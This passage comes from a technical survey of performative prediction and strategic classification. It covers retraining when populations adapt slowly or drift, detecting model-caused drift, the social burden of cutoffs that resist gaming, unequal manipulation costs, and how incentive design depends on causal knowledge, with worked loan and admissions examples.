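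The stricter condition is necessary because memory can amplify a response as well as delay it. In Brown and colleagues' counterexample, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the sum of the previous outcome and the forecast, and the loss is squared error. With ε = 0.6, the condition for the case without memory holds, yet retraining from a forecast of 1 gives 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on without limit. Raising the forecast by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 at once, and eventually by 1.5 if the higher forecast stays in place, because part of each rise carries over into the next round. In general, settled data can move by up to ε/(1 − ε) per unit of change in the model. Using this number as the sensitivity in the condition for the case without memory gives the stricter condition.

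The result is conservative because a single ε has to bound both memory and response. In the first listening example, ε is 0.5 and β equals γ, so the left-hand side is exactly 1 and the theorem does not apply, even though retraining converges.

Brown and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who alter their features to look safer. They used three copies of a set of 18,357 credit records as three groups of applicants. The first group responded to the current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. Retraining every round converged in less time at all three response strengths they tested. At the two lower strengths, waiting three rounds between retrainings reduced the number of retrainings needed to converge, and both methods reached high accuracy long before the models stopped changing. A bank that cares only about accuracy may therefore not need to wait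 for convergence in those cases.

Slow information also disadvantaged applicants. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. Brown and colleagues had expected waiting to reduce this disparity, since it lets everyone catch up, but found no clear advantage in waiting.

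The natural measure of performance for a model that stays in place is its loss on data from the population after it has settled in response to that model. Brown and colleagues call the model with the lowest such loss optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this definition assumes the learner deploys only one model. A learner who could plan a sequence of models might do better, for example by using one model to change people's habits and another to benefit from the change.

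### Gradual change in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions to earn reward over many steps, and its environment determines what each action earns and what situation it leads to. When the environment consists of people, such as a chatbot's users, it may change gradually as they get used to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting each round's environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. It limits the two effects separately, with ι for the policy and ε for the previous environment.

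A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment that results from its continued use. To guarantee that retraining converges, Rank and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as a policy concentrates on fewer situations and actions. A heavier penalty makes retraining steadier, but the resulting policy may earn less reward.

A learner can retrain every round or redeploy the same policy for k rounds before retraining. Redeployment multiplies the penalty required for the guarantee by roughly ι, so it helps most when the policy has little immediate effect. It also requires less frequent retraining, but may take more rounds.

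Suppose there are 100 combinations of situation and action, future reward loses 10% of its value per step, ε is 0.9, ι is 0.1, and the environment changes by at most 1 per round. Retraining every round is guaranteed to get within 0.01 of the stable behaviour after about 164 rounds. Redeployment is guaranteed to get that close with only 8 retrainings, but each takes 66 rounds, for a total of 528.

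Redeployment also discards all data collected before the last of the k rounds. Rank and colleagues propose a mixed method that uses data from every round since the last retraining, with each round supplying v times as many cases as the one before. Their theorem requires v > 1/ε. With ε = 0.9 and v = 1.2, the final round supplies only about a sixth of the cases if k is large. The method helps most when the environment changes slowly, because older data are then still informative.

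Rank and colleagues tested the three methods in a simulated grid world. The learner proposed moves, and a second agent, acting as the environment, could override them for a penalty. In each round, the second agent moved either 50% or 15% of the way towards its new response. The mixed method settled fastest in both cases, even though it retrained only every third round. It was also fastest when the second agent moved 95% of the way at once, which is surprising because old data should then be of little use. They think the larger number of cases reduced the noise enough to outweigh the bias. They measured how quickly each run approached its own final behaviour, not how good that behaviour was, though the three methods ended with similar rewards.

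### A target that moves by itself

In both of these models, the history of deployments determines everything that happens to the population. Lee and Zrnic add change from outside. In their partially performative prediction, the data in round t come from

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and α_t is its share of the data. The response D(θ) has no memory here, so the framework covers outside drift but not slow adaptation.

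Each round now has its own stable model, and the learner can at best follow it. Lee and Zrnic measure success by stability regret, the total amount by which the performative risk of the deployed models exceeds that of each round's stable model. For retraining every round, they prove that it is at most

(L/(1 − c)) · (S + M), with c = (1 − α_min)ρ.

S is the starting distance from the first stable model, M is the total distance the stable model moves over all rounds, L is the most the performative risk can change per unit of change in the model, and α_min is the lowest share of outside data in any round. The guarantee requires c to be below 1.

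Suppose that 80% of the music service's listeners respond to its forecast, now without delay, and settle at 4 + 0.5θ hours. The other 20% ignore it and listen for 8 hours on average. The stable forecast is again 8. If the second group's average then rises by 0.3 hours a month, the stable forecast rises by 0.1 hours a month. Each monthly retraining removes 60% of the gap to the current stable forecast, but the stable forecast has risen again by the time the new forecast is in place. The forecast eventually stays about 0.17 hours below the stable one.

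If the drift never slows down, M grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and so does the bound on regret. The theorem guarantees that average regret goes to zero only if M grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Hardt describes an intermediate case in which the environment repeats itself, as with the seasons. If feedback is weak enough, retraining then settles into a repeating cycle instead of a single model.

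Outside data therefore weaken the feedback but also move the learner's target. Lee and Zrnic illustrated this with records of 30,000 credit-card customers, a simulated strategic response and an outside group whose average features were either fixed or redrawn at random every round. A larger share of outside data reduced the regret when the averages were fixed and increased it when they were redrawn.

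A learner can also aim for each round's optimal model. Lee and Zrnic do this by trial and error, deploying two slightly different models at once, each on half of the population. Both halves experience the same outside drift, so comparing them isolates the effect of changing the model. If the performative risk is convex in every round, the regret after T rounds is at most on the order of d√T·(1 + M′), where d is the number of parameters and M′ is the total movement of the optimal model. This guarantee is weaker because it ensures vanishing average regret only if M′ grows more slowly than √T.

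Unlike these guarantees, Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for no-regret algorithms covers a population that has memory and also drifts for outside reasons, because it extends to data that depend in any way on past models.

### Detecting drift that the model causes

When a bank's data changes, ordinary drift detectors cannot show whether the bank's own model is responsible. They detect changes in the data or rising errors, whatever the cause. An error-based detector can miss self-fulfilling predictions because these may make the model look more accurate.

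*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment instead. Its method, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, it might divide applicants into bands by income and predict repayment in one band and default in the next. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions. If favourable predictions attract more applicants of the same kind, applicants in a band should become more common while the pattern predicts repayment for that band. Drift from other causes is unlikely to follow the same schedule.

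For each class of outcome, the method measures how the mix of cases changes from the first 100 cases of each trial to the last 100. A statistical test then compares the changes under correct predictions with those under incorrect ones.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with 100,000 cases. They varied the feedback strength, which is how much each matching prediction added to the weight of similar cases. The weights started between 0 and 1. When only one class had feedback, the method detected it in 72% of runs at a strength of 0.001 and in 94% at 0.01. At 0.0001, the detection rate was 10%, the same as with no feedback.

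Across the experiments without feedback, false detections occurred in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but 20% is far above the 1% significance level they set for the test. A single detection is therefore weak evidence that a model is changing its data.

The method worked well under sudden outside changes unless they came more often than the predictions swapped. Gradual drift rarely caused wrong results in the simulations, but it could if a cluster of cases moved from one band to another during a trial. Gower-Winter and colleagues also added simulated feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the water-quality and loan data at all but the lowest feedback strength. It failed completely on the credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. They had no real dataset with known model-caused drift to test the method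 on.

The method also works poorly alongside a model that is already influencing people. In one simulation, CheckerBoard detected feedback in every run when it made all the predictions. The detection rate fell to 58% when a simple threshold model made a quarter of them, and to 4% when that model made half. The threshold model had quickly pushed the population into a stable state, and the data then stopped changing. A model can therefore have a large influence on its data without leaving any drift to detect.

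Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unethical or infeasible. Slow adaptation makes this problem worse because each trial has to last long enough for people to respond. If borrowers take years to change their finances, the bank would have to make deliberately wrong lending decisions for years.

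## Strategic classification: people who change their features

Most of the results so far assume nothing about the distribution map except a limit on how fast it can change. Strategic classification derives the map from what people want. An applicant who knows how a bank scores her will change her record if the loan is worth more to her than the change costs. A bank that knows the benefit and the cost can work out what data a rule will produce before deploying it.

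### The game

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant. Jury, here the bank, publishes a rule f that accepts some features and rejects others. Contestant stands for the whole population of applicants, sees the rule and chooses new features for each person. Changing x to x′ costs c(x, x′), and both players know this cost function. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, a person with features x chooses the best response:

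Δ(x) = the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′).

People whom the rule already accepts stay where they are. Everyone else finds the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, and makes it only if the cost is less than 1. The true label, here whether the person would repay, depends on the original features and does not change, so this model does not cover effort that makes someone a better borrower. Jury's payoff is the share of people whom the rule classifies correctly after they have moved.

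Suppose a bank's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with 0.5 or more are qualified, meaning they would repay a loan, and the rest would default. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody raises their score by more than 0.2.

A cutoff of 0.5 makes no errors on the original scores. But once the bank publishes it, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 moves up to 0.5, and the bank wrongly accepts 20% of the population. With a cutoff of 0.7, applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 move up to 0.7, those below 0.5 would have to move too far for it to be worth it, and the bank makes no errors.

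Perdomo and colleagues turn this game into a distribution map. Each sample from D(θ) is a person drawn from the original population, with their features changed to their best response to the rule θ and their label unchanged. With a cutoff of 0.6, scores up to 0.4 and above 0.6 stay the same, and the fifth of the population between 0.4 and 0.6 moves to exactly 0.6.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other player then responds. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks the move that gives it the best result after that response. Here the leader is the bank, and its best move is the rule with the lowest loss on the data that the rule itself induces. This rule is by definition the performatively optimal model, and in the example it is the cutoff of 0.7.

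### Stable cutoffs

A bank that does not know its applicants' costs might retrain. Suppose it has deployed a cutoff τ between 0.5 and 0.7, and that it learns who would have repaid even among the people it rejects. A fifth of the population now has a score of exactly τ. Those in this group who would default make up 0.7 − τ of the population, and those who would repay make up τ − 0.5. The bank cannot tell them apart, so it has to accept or reject them all. Accepting them is at least as good as rejecting them if τ is 0.6 or more.

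Every cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 is therefore stable if the bank keeps its current rule when another fits equally well. The error falls from 10% of the population at 0.6 to zero at 0.7. Above 0.7, some qualified people give up and keep their original scores, and a bank that retrains on these data returns to a cutoff of 0.5.

Retraining from 0.5 leads to the worst of the stable cutoffs. If the bank can change its cutoff only in steps of 0.01, it first moves to 0.51 to exclude the crowd at 0.50. The crowd follows to 0.51, so the bank moves to 0.52. The cutoff reaches 0.60 after ten rounds and stays there. On the data the bank then has, keeping the cutoff at 0.60 wrongly accepts 10% of the population, while raising it to 0.61 would wrongly reject 11%. The bank cannot tell from those data that a cutoff of 0.70 would eliminate the errors.

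The condition about ties also matters. When the cutoff is 0.7, nobody is left between 0.5 and 0.7, so any cutoff in that gap fits the data perfectly. A learner that chooses the middle of the gap, as maximum-margin methods do, would lower the cutoff to 0.6 and start making errors again.

The theorem that guarantees a single stable model does not apply here because the bank's loss is an error count, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The distribution map does change slowly enough, since changing the cutoff by 0.01 moves the data by at most 0.004 in earth mover's distance.

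The stable range also depends on everyone responding. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) shows that when some people respond to the rule and others ignore it, there may be no stable cutoff, even locally, and retraining oscillates. If 10% of the applicants in the example ignore the rule, the cutoff rises from 0.50 to 0.59 and then drops back to 0.50, because the bank finds that some of the people it rejected were qualified but had ignored the rule.

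### Who pays for a robust rule

The cutoff of 0.7 removes the bank's errors without reducing the amount of gaming. At either cutoff, a fifth of the population moves, at an average cost of 0.5 each. The movers are unqualified when the cutoff is 0.5, but at 0.7 they are qualified people whom the bank would have accepted without moving if nobody could change their score.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost to qualified people the social burden:

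B(f) = E[lowest cost of getting accepted by f | the person is qualified].

At a cutoff of 0.7, the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7 make up 40% of all qualified people, so the burden is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For any cutoff τ of 0.5 or more, the burden is 5(τ − 0.5)².

| Cutoff | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Social burden | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
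| 0.65 | 5% | 0 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes (and optimal) |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5% | 0.31 | No |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever looking like a better prospect takes effort and looking like a worse one takes none. Any rule more accurate than the naive cutoff imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg rule imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering, because cutoffs above it are worse for both sides.

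How far the bank should raise the cutoff depends on how much weight it gives the burden. Raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces the error rate from 10% to zero but quadruples the burden. If the bank weighted the error rate and the burden equally, it would choose 0.6, where their sum is 0.15, compared with 0.2 at both 0.5 and 0.7.

Milli and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the equilibrium cutoffs, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, form an interval with the Stackelberg cutoff at the top. In the example, this interval runs from 0.6 to 0.7. They see this as an argument for the lower equilibria, which impose less of a burden. They suggest raising a cutoff gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new system. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

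The loss can also penalize gaming itself. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) describes work by Lechner and colleagues in which a rule counts as correct on a person only if it classifies their original features correctly and gives them no reason to change them. By this stricter measure, every cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example has a loss of 20%, so 0.7 no longer has an advantage.

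### Unequal costs

A single cutoff can treat two groups differently even if their scores are identical. Suppose half of the applicants, group A, still pay 5 per unit, while the other half, group B, pay 10. Members of B can gain only from moves of less than 0.1. The cutoff that makes no errors is 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B, but the bank must publish one rule for everyone. If it chooses 0.65, it accepts members of A who started above 0.45 and members of B who started above 0.55, so some unqualified members of A get loans while some qualified members of B are rejected.

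*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows this pattern in a more general model with several features. Even a bank that knows both groups' costs exactly makes errors that favour the group with lower costs. Group B's social burden is also twice group A's at any cutoff, so the gap widens as the bank raises its cutoff.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the group with higher costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the bank in the example loses more by rejecting a good borrower than by accepting a bad one, so it starts with a cutoff of 0.6, which rejects no good borrowers. It then pays half of group B's costs, so that both groups pay 5 per unit. The groups now respond alike, so the bank can raise its cutoff to 0.7 and make no errors.

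Members of A who started between 0.4 and 0.5 lose their loans, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 pay more than before. In group B, the same people get loans, but they also pay more. Someone with a score of 0.6 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5 even with the subsidy. Only the bank can gain, and it does so only if avoiding errors saves it more than the subsidy costs. Everyone else would prefer that nobody could change their score.

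Milli and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores to look for the conditions that produce gaps in burden between groups. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, a higher cutoff therefore widens this gap. That cost is an assumption, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

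### Retraining in a credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on the credit records that Brown and colleagues later reused in their study of slow adaptation. About 45% of the people had defaulted. Each record has ten features, and people in the simulation can change three of them: the share of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans.

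The bank fits a logistic regression with a quadratic penalty, and a higher value of θ·x means a higher predicted risk of default. There is no cutoff, and every applicant simply wants to look as safe as possible. Their benefit is −θ·x′ and their cost is ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so each maximizes

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ for the three features people can change. A larger ε makes these features easier to change, so people change them more. The sensitivity of the distribution map is also ε, because switching from θ to θ′ moves each person's features by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.

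Perdomo and colleagues ran the simulation with ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. Only ε = 0.01 satisfies the condition that the influence ratio be below 1. In a version with two features, both open to manipulation, retraining converged to a model close to the optimal one at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100.

The guarantee is very conservative for this population. With the penalty used, it covers no ε above about 0.027, yet retraining still worked at a value hundreds of times larger.

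However, gaming is unusually harmless in this simulation. All applicants shift their features by the same amount in the same direction, so any given linear model still ranks them in the same order. In the cutoff example, by contrast, a fifth of the population ends up with the same score, and the bank can no longer tell which of them would repay. The simulation is a good test of whether retraining converges, but it is little help in estimating how much information real gaming would destroy.

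Results in strategic classification also depend on which features people can change. In their simulation with credit-card customers, Lee and Zrnic let applicants change 11 of 17 features, including education and payment history.

### When the best rule is easy to find

If the bank uses a single score, it can find the best rule by calculating how each cutoff would perform. Using many features allows an enormous number of rules, and whether the bank can find a good one depends on the cost function.

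Hardt and colleagues show that the problem is tractable for separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

The cost of buying books to impress a school has this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. With such costs, everyone who changes their features changes them to the same x′, the accepted one with the lowest c₂. If that lowest value is m, a person gets accepted exactly when c₁(x) is above m − 1, so even a complicated published rule has the same effect as a cutoff on c₁(x).

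The bank can therefore search for the best cutoff on c₁, as in the one-score example. This works even if the true pattern of who repays is too complex for any efficient algorithm to learn. Gaming obscures the finer details of that pattern, so the bank does no worse by ignoring them.

The best rule is harder to find under other cost functions. If people can choose the lowest-cost of k separable ways to change their features, the running time of Hardt and colleagues' method grows exponentially with k. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if the costs behave like distances.

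They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function reflected the revenue spammers lose by changing a message, since removing the malicious link makes the message useless to them. Their rule classified more accurately than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was substantially wrong. A hybrid of the two rules often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming well.

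### Applicants who arrive one at a time

In the online version of the game, the bank has to learn while it makes decisions. Applicants arrive one by one. For each applicant, the bank publishes a rule, the applicant responds, and the bank then learns the true label. The usual measure of success is the largest number of mistakes the bank can make, whatever the order of applicants. Most of the results below assume that some rule in a known class would make no mistakes.

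Recent work often replaces the cost function with a manipulation graph. Each possible set of features is a point, and an arrow from x to x′ means that a person with features x can change them to x′. A person whose current features would be rejected changes them to features that would be accepted, if an arrow connects the two.

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) found in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that gaming cannot make a learnable problem unlearnable if each point has at most k outgoing arrows. When the bank knows the graph and learns from a random sample, it needs about log k times as many cases as it would without gaming. Without the limit on arrows, even some very easy problems become impossible to learn.

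When applicants arrive one at a time, the bank can make far fewer mistakes if it sees their original features before it publishes a rule. Let d be the number of mistakes that are unavoidable without gaming. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best achievable number of mistakes is about d·log k if the bank sees the original features first, and about d·k for deterministic methods if it does not. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, that is about 100 mistakes or fewer, depending on constants, compared with 10,000.

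A simple example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a person with a plain record can change it to any of 1,000 special records, and a person with a special record can change it only to the plain one. The correct rule accepts exactly one special record, but the bank doesn't know which. People who start with the plain record count as qualified because they can change it to the accepted one, but people who start with any of the other 999 special records don't, because they can't reach the accepted one in one step.

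A bank that sees each applicant's original record before setting its rule for that applicant makes at most one mistake. If the original record is plain, the bank accepts any special record from that applicant. If it is special, the bank rejects every record until it learns that it has rejected a qualified person, whose record is the correct one.

A bank that must publish its rule first can make 999 mistakes. If it rejects every record, the next applicant may have a plain record and be qualified. If it accepts the plain record, an unqualified applicant can switch to it. If it accepts only some special records, the next applicant may be unqualified and have started with one of them, and the bank's mistake rules out only that record.

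These are worst cases, in which applicants arrive in the least helpful order, but they still suggest that records from before anyone knew the rule are valuable. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a college that can see an applicant's grades from sophomore year.

### Costs the bank does not know

So far, the bank has known what each applicant can change. In practice, a college doesn't know which students can afford to retake an entrance exam five times. Shao and colleagues study a bank that knows how to measure distances between features but not how far each applicant can move theirs.

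Strategic Halving discards at least half of the remaining candidate rules after every mistake, so with a million candidates it makes at most about 20 mistakes. For example, suppose the remaining candidates are cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9, the bank publishes the middle one, 0.7, and an applicant has a score of 0.4.

If the applicant reaches 0.7 and turns out to be unqualified, the correct cutoff must be above 0.7, because the applicant could have reached any lower cutoff too. If the applicant is qualified but does not reach 0.7, the correct cutoff must be below 0.7. Either mistake rules out half of the candidate cutoffs, although the bank never learns exactly how far the applicant could have moved.

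With several features, the order of the candidates depends on where the applicant starts, so the bank must see the original features first. The method also assumes that anyone who can reach a distant point can reach every nearer one. If people can have arbitrary sets of possible changes, knowing that someone can reach one rule's accepted region doesn't help the bank tell whether they can reach another's. Shao and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, even if the bank sees both the original and the changed features, which makes learning impractical in the worst case when there are many candidates.

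A bank can do much better if it has a list of possible manipulation graphs and one of them is correct. Cohen and colleagues show that not knowing which one is correct then adds only about the logarithm of the list's length to the roughly d·k·log k mistakes. A list of a million graphs would add about 20 mistakes. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) obtains a similar logarithmic term by running a separate learner for each possible graph and combining their predictions. It also covers lists that contain no correct graph, with a guarantee that weakens as the best graph on the list gets less accurate.

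A learner therefore loses little by not knowing which of many theories about people is true, but it can lose a great deal by having no theory. The hard part in practice is writing a list of theories that includes one close to the truth.

### Hidden rules

A bank could try to prevent gaming by keeping its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is reliable, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who estimate the rule from data such as other people's features and results.

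Imperfect guesses can hurt the bank as well as the applicants. Suppose the bank keeps its cutoff of 0.7 secret and applicants believe it is 0.6. Those between 0.4 and 0.6 make the effort to move up to 0.6, and the bank rejects them all. It also rejects those between 0.6 and 0.7, who stay where they are because they think they are above the cutoff. Every qualified person who started below 0.7 is rejected, and the error rises from zero to 20%. If applicants instead believe the cutoff is 0.8, those between 0.5 and 0.6 don't try to move up, and the error is 10%.

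The cutoff of 0.7 works only because qualified people know how much they must change their features to reach it. A bank that kept its rule secret would need a lower cutoff, and the right one depends on what applicants believe. A secret cutoff of 0.5 works perfectly if secrecy stops applicants from changing their features at all. If they guess the cutoff correctly, the bank again wrongly accepts 20% of the population.

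### Random rules

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the game to published rules that give each applicant a probability of acceptance. In the cutoff example, suppose this probability is 0 up to a score of 0.4, rises steadily to 1 at 0.6, and stays there. Raising a score by 0.01 then increases the chance of a loan by at most 0.05, which is equal to the cost of raising it. Nobody gains by changing their score, so everyone keeps the one they have.

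The bank now makes an error on 5% of the population, split evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A fixed cutoff of 0.65 has the same error rate, but it makes a fifth of the population spend resources to change their scores. The drawback, as with stable mixtures, is that the bank treats identical applicants differently. Someone with a score of 0.5, who would repay, gets a loan only half the time.

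The benefit depends on when people learn the result of the draw. Shao and colleagues describe two versions of the game, both from 2023 work by Ahmadi and co-authors. In one, people respond to the probabilities, as above. In the other, the bank draws a fixed rule at random and people respond to that rule.

The difference is large in the example. If nobody moves, drawing a cutoff at random from between 0.4 and 0.6 gives every score the same probability of acceptance as before. But if the bank announces the cutoff it drew before people respond, they move up to it as they would to any other cutoff. The average error is then 20%, no better than with the naive cutoff of 0.5.

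## Gaming and genuine improvement

Gaming changes a feature but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both. The strategic classification models discussed so far allow only gaming, since they assume that an applicant who changes her features is exactly as likely to repay as before. This assumption is often wrong. For example, someone who pays off debts to raise her credit score may also become a safer borrower.

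Test preparation can be gaming or genuine improvement. Suppose a university wants to admit students who will get good grades, and applicants can prepare for its entrance test in two ways. Subject teaching gives them knowledge, which raises both their test score and their later grades. Drilling teaches them the format of the test, which raises only the score. In a causal graph, arrows run from subject teaching to knowledge, and from knowledge to both the score and the grades. The only arrow from drilling runs to the score, and no arrow runs from the score to the grades.

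Records from earlier years may not show this structure. If ambitious students take both kinds of preparation, both will correlate with good grades. The difference appears only when someone changes one without changing the other.

### Which effort a rule can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a student who divides a fixed number of hours among several activities, with x_j hours going to activity j. The evaluator cannot see the hours. She sees only features such as test scores:

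F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j).

Here α_ji is the contribution of an hour of activity j to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator publishes a rule that turns features into a grade, and the student chooses how many hours to spend on each activity to maximize that grade.

Suppose the test score is the only feature, and an hour of subject teaching adds 2 points to it while an hour of drilling adds 3. Every student then drills. Rewarding the score more generously doesn't help, because it makes both activities more valuable in the same proportion.

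A second feature can help, even if students can game that one too. Suppose an hour of subject teaching also adds 2 points to coursework, and an hour of copying answers adds 3. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use these numbers for a class in which students can cheat on the test.) If the test has weight w and coursework has weight 1 − w, an hour of subject teaching adds 2 points to the grade, drilling adds 3w and copying adds 3(1 − w). With equal weights, drilling and copying add only 1.5 points each, so students learn the subject. They do the same for any w between ⅓ and ⅔. If a university gave the test a weight of 0.9 because the test had predicted grades well in the past, students would drill instead.

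Whether any rule can induce learning depends on what else the student could do with the time. A student who skips an hour of learning the subject needs 40 minutes of drilling and 40 minutes of copying to get the same marks, which is 80 minutes in total. If drilling and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough. The student would then get the same marks with 12 minutes to spare, so no rule that rewards higher marks could induce an hour of learning.

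Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no such trade saves time, some weighted sum of the features induces the desired effort, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. A weighted sum can therefore induce any effort that a more complicated rule can, as long as that rule rewards higher features.

The evaluator needs to know the α's. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the problem to features that affect one another and to people who know the rule only partly. Even with full information, a good rule can be hard to compute.

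### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, measure the improvement that a rule f induces as

I(f) = E[outcome after people respond to f] − E[outcome before].

A rule can produce improvement even if none of the features it uses cause the outcome. The test score does not cause later grades, but a rule that rewards only the score still produces improvement if teaching the subject is the easiest way to raise the score.

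They argue that anyone who can reliably design improving rules must be able to tell causes from effects. Imagine a solver that takes the joint distribution of features and outcomes, together with the costs of changing each feature. It returns a rule with I(f) > 0, or correctly reports that none exists. Now take two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction. Programmers who contribute to open-source projects tend to be skilled, for instance, either because contributing builds skill or because skilled people contribute. The solver can settle the question:

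1. Make skill the outcome and contributions a feature. Add a copy of each person's original number of contributions to the record.
2. Make changes to contributions free, and make every other change cost more than any decision is worth. People can now respond only by changing their contributions.
3. Ask the solver for a rule that improves skill.

If contributing builds skill, some change in contributions raises average skill. A rule can reward exactly that change by using the saved copy to set each person's target, so the solver must return a rule. If skill instead causes contributions, changing contributions does not affect skill, and the solver must report failure. Repeating this test for every linked pair reveals the direction of every causal arrow. These directions cannot in general be determined from observational records, so no solver can always succeed using such records alone.

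The same reasoning applies to cost functions that are positive only for changes that raise the expected outcome. Milli and colleagues assumed such costs when they measured social burden.

Miller, Milli and Hardt note that these are not hardness results in themselves, since they don't show that designing incentives takes an impractical amount of computing or data once the causal structure is known. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. This assumption holds in a broad class of models where independent noise is added to each variable, but it fails if, for example, a cause only makes its effect more variable.

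The reduction also needs a solver that works on every problem, including ones with artificial costs. A university that finds one good rule may have been lucky. The solver also has only existing records, whereas a real university can publish a rule and observe the results.

### Learning causes from people's responses

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) treats each published rule as an experiment. The university first publishes a rule that rewards nothing, then one rule for each feature that rewards only that feature. It measures how much each reward changes average outcomes and weights the features in the final rule in proportion to these changes. If rewarding subject teaching raises average grades and rewarding drilling does not, the final rule puts all the weight on subject teaching. The method assumes that outcomes are linear in the features and that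 effort has a quadratic cost, but the university need not see every cause or know what applicants can do.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary retraining can also reveal causes. Suppose applications list each student's hours of subject teaching and hours of drilling, both measured from the average. An hour of subject teaching adds 1 point to later grades, and an hour of drilling adds nothing. In the old records, each student's two numbers are equal. Weights of 1 on teaching and 0 on drilling therefore fit the records perfectly, but so do 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1.

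The university happens to publish weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Drilling is cheaper than subject teaching, so each new applicant adds two hours of it. Their predicted grades rise by 1 point, but their actual grades don't change. This gaming exposes the useless feature, because only weights of 1 and 0 fit both the old and the new records. The university switches to those weights, and the next applicants pay for subject teaching instead.

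This works only under several conditions. The changes have to be real, because someone who lies about having had subject teaching learns nothing from it, and the university would wrongly conclude that such teaching is useless. Outcomes must be linear in the features, and hidden influences on outcomes must be unrelated to those features. The model also has each person change one feature at a time, because if everyone added both kinds of preparation in the same proportion, no amount of data would separate the effects of the two.

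People must also try raising every feature for the learner to find the true weights, and retraining may never lead them to do so. In an example from Bechavod and colleagues, two features have true weights of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and each person can raise one feature by 1. If the initial rule favours the feature worth 1, everyone raises that feature. The data then fit a weight of 1 for that feature and any weight for the other. A standard way to break the tie is to pick the smallest weights, which are 1 and 0, so everyone keeps raising the less valuable feature forever.

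Their remedy is to break ties the other way, by giving large weights to directions that nobody has tried. With enough people per round, the learner then recovers all the true weights. But the published rule heavily rewards things that may turn out to be worthless, and people will put effort into them in the meantime.

Hidden causes create a different problem, which Shavit and colleagues illustrate with car insurance. The insurer can't see how carefully people drive. Minivan owners drive carefully because many are parents, so minivan ownership helps predict accident costs, but buying a minivan for the discount makes nobody safer. Rewarding people for owning a new car does make them safer, because they drive carefully to protect it, although owning the car has no direct effect on accident costs. In the example, a motorcycle licence directly lowers expected costs, but getting one makes people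 more reckless. The most accurate rule, the rule that leads to the best outcomes and the rule with the correct causal weights can therefore all differ.

Experiments of this kind also reduce accuracy while they run, and they need new people each round and outcomes that arrive soon.

### People who can both game and improve

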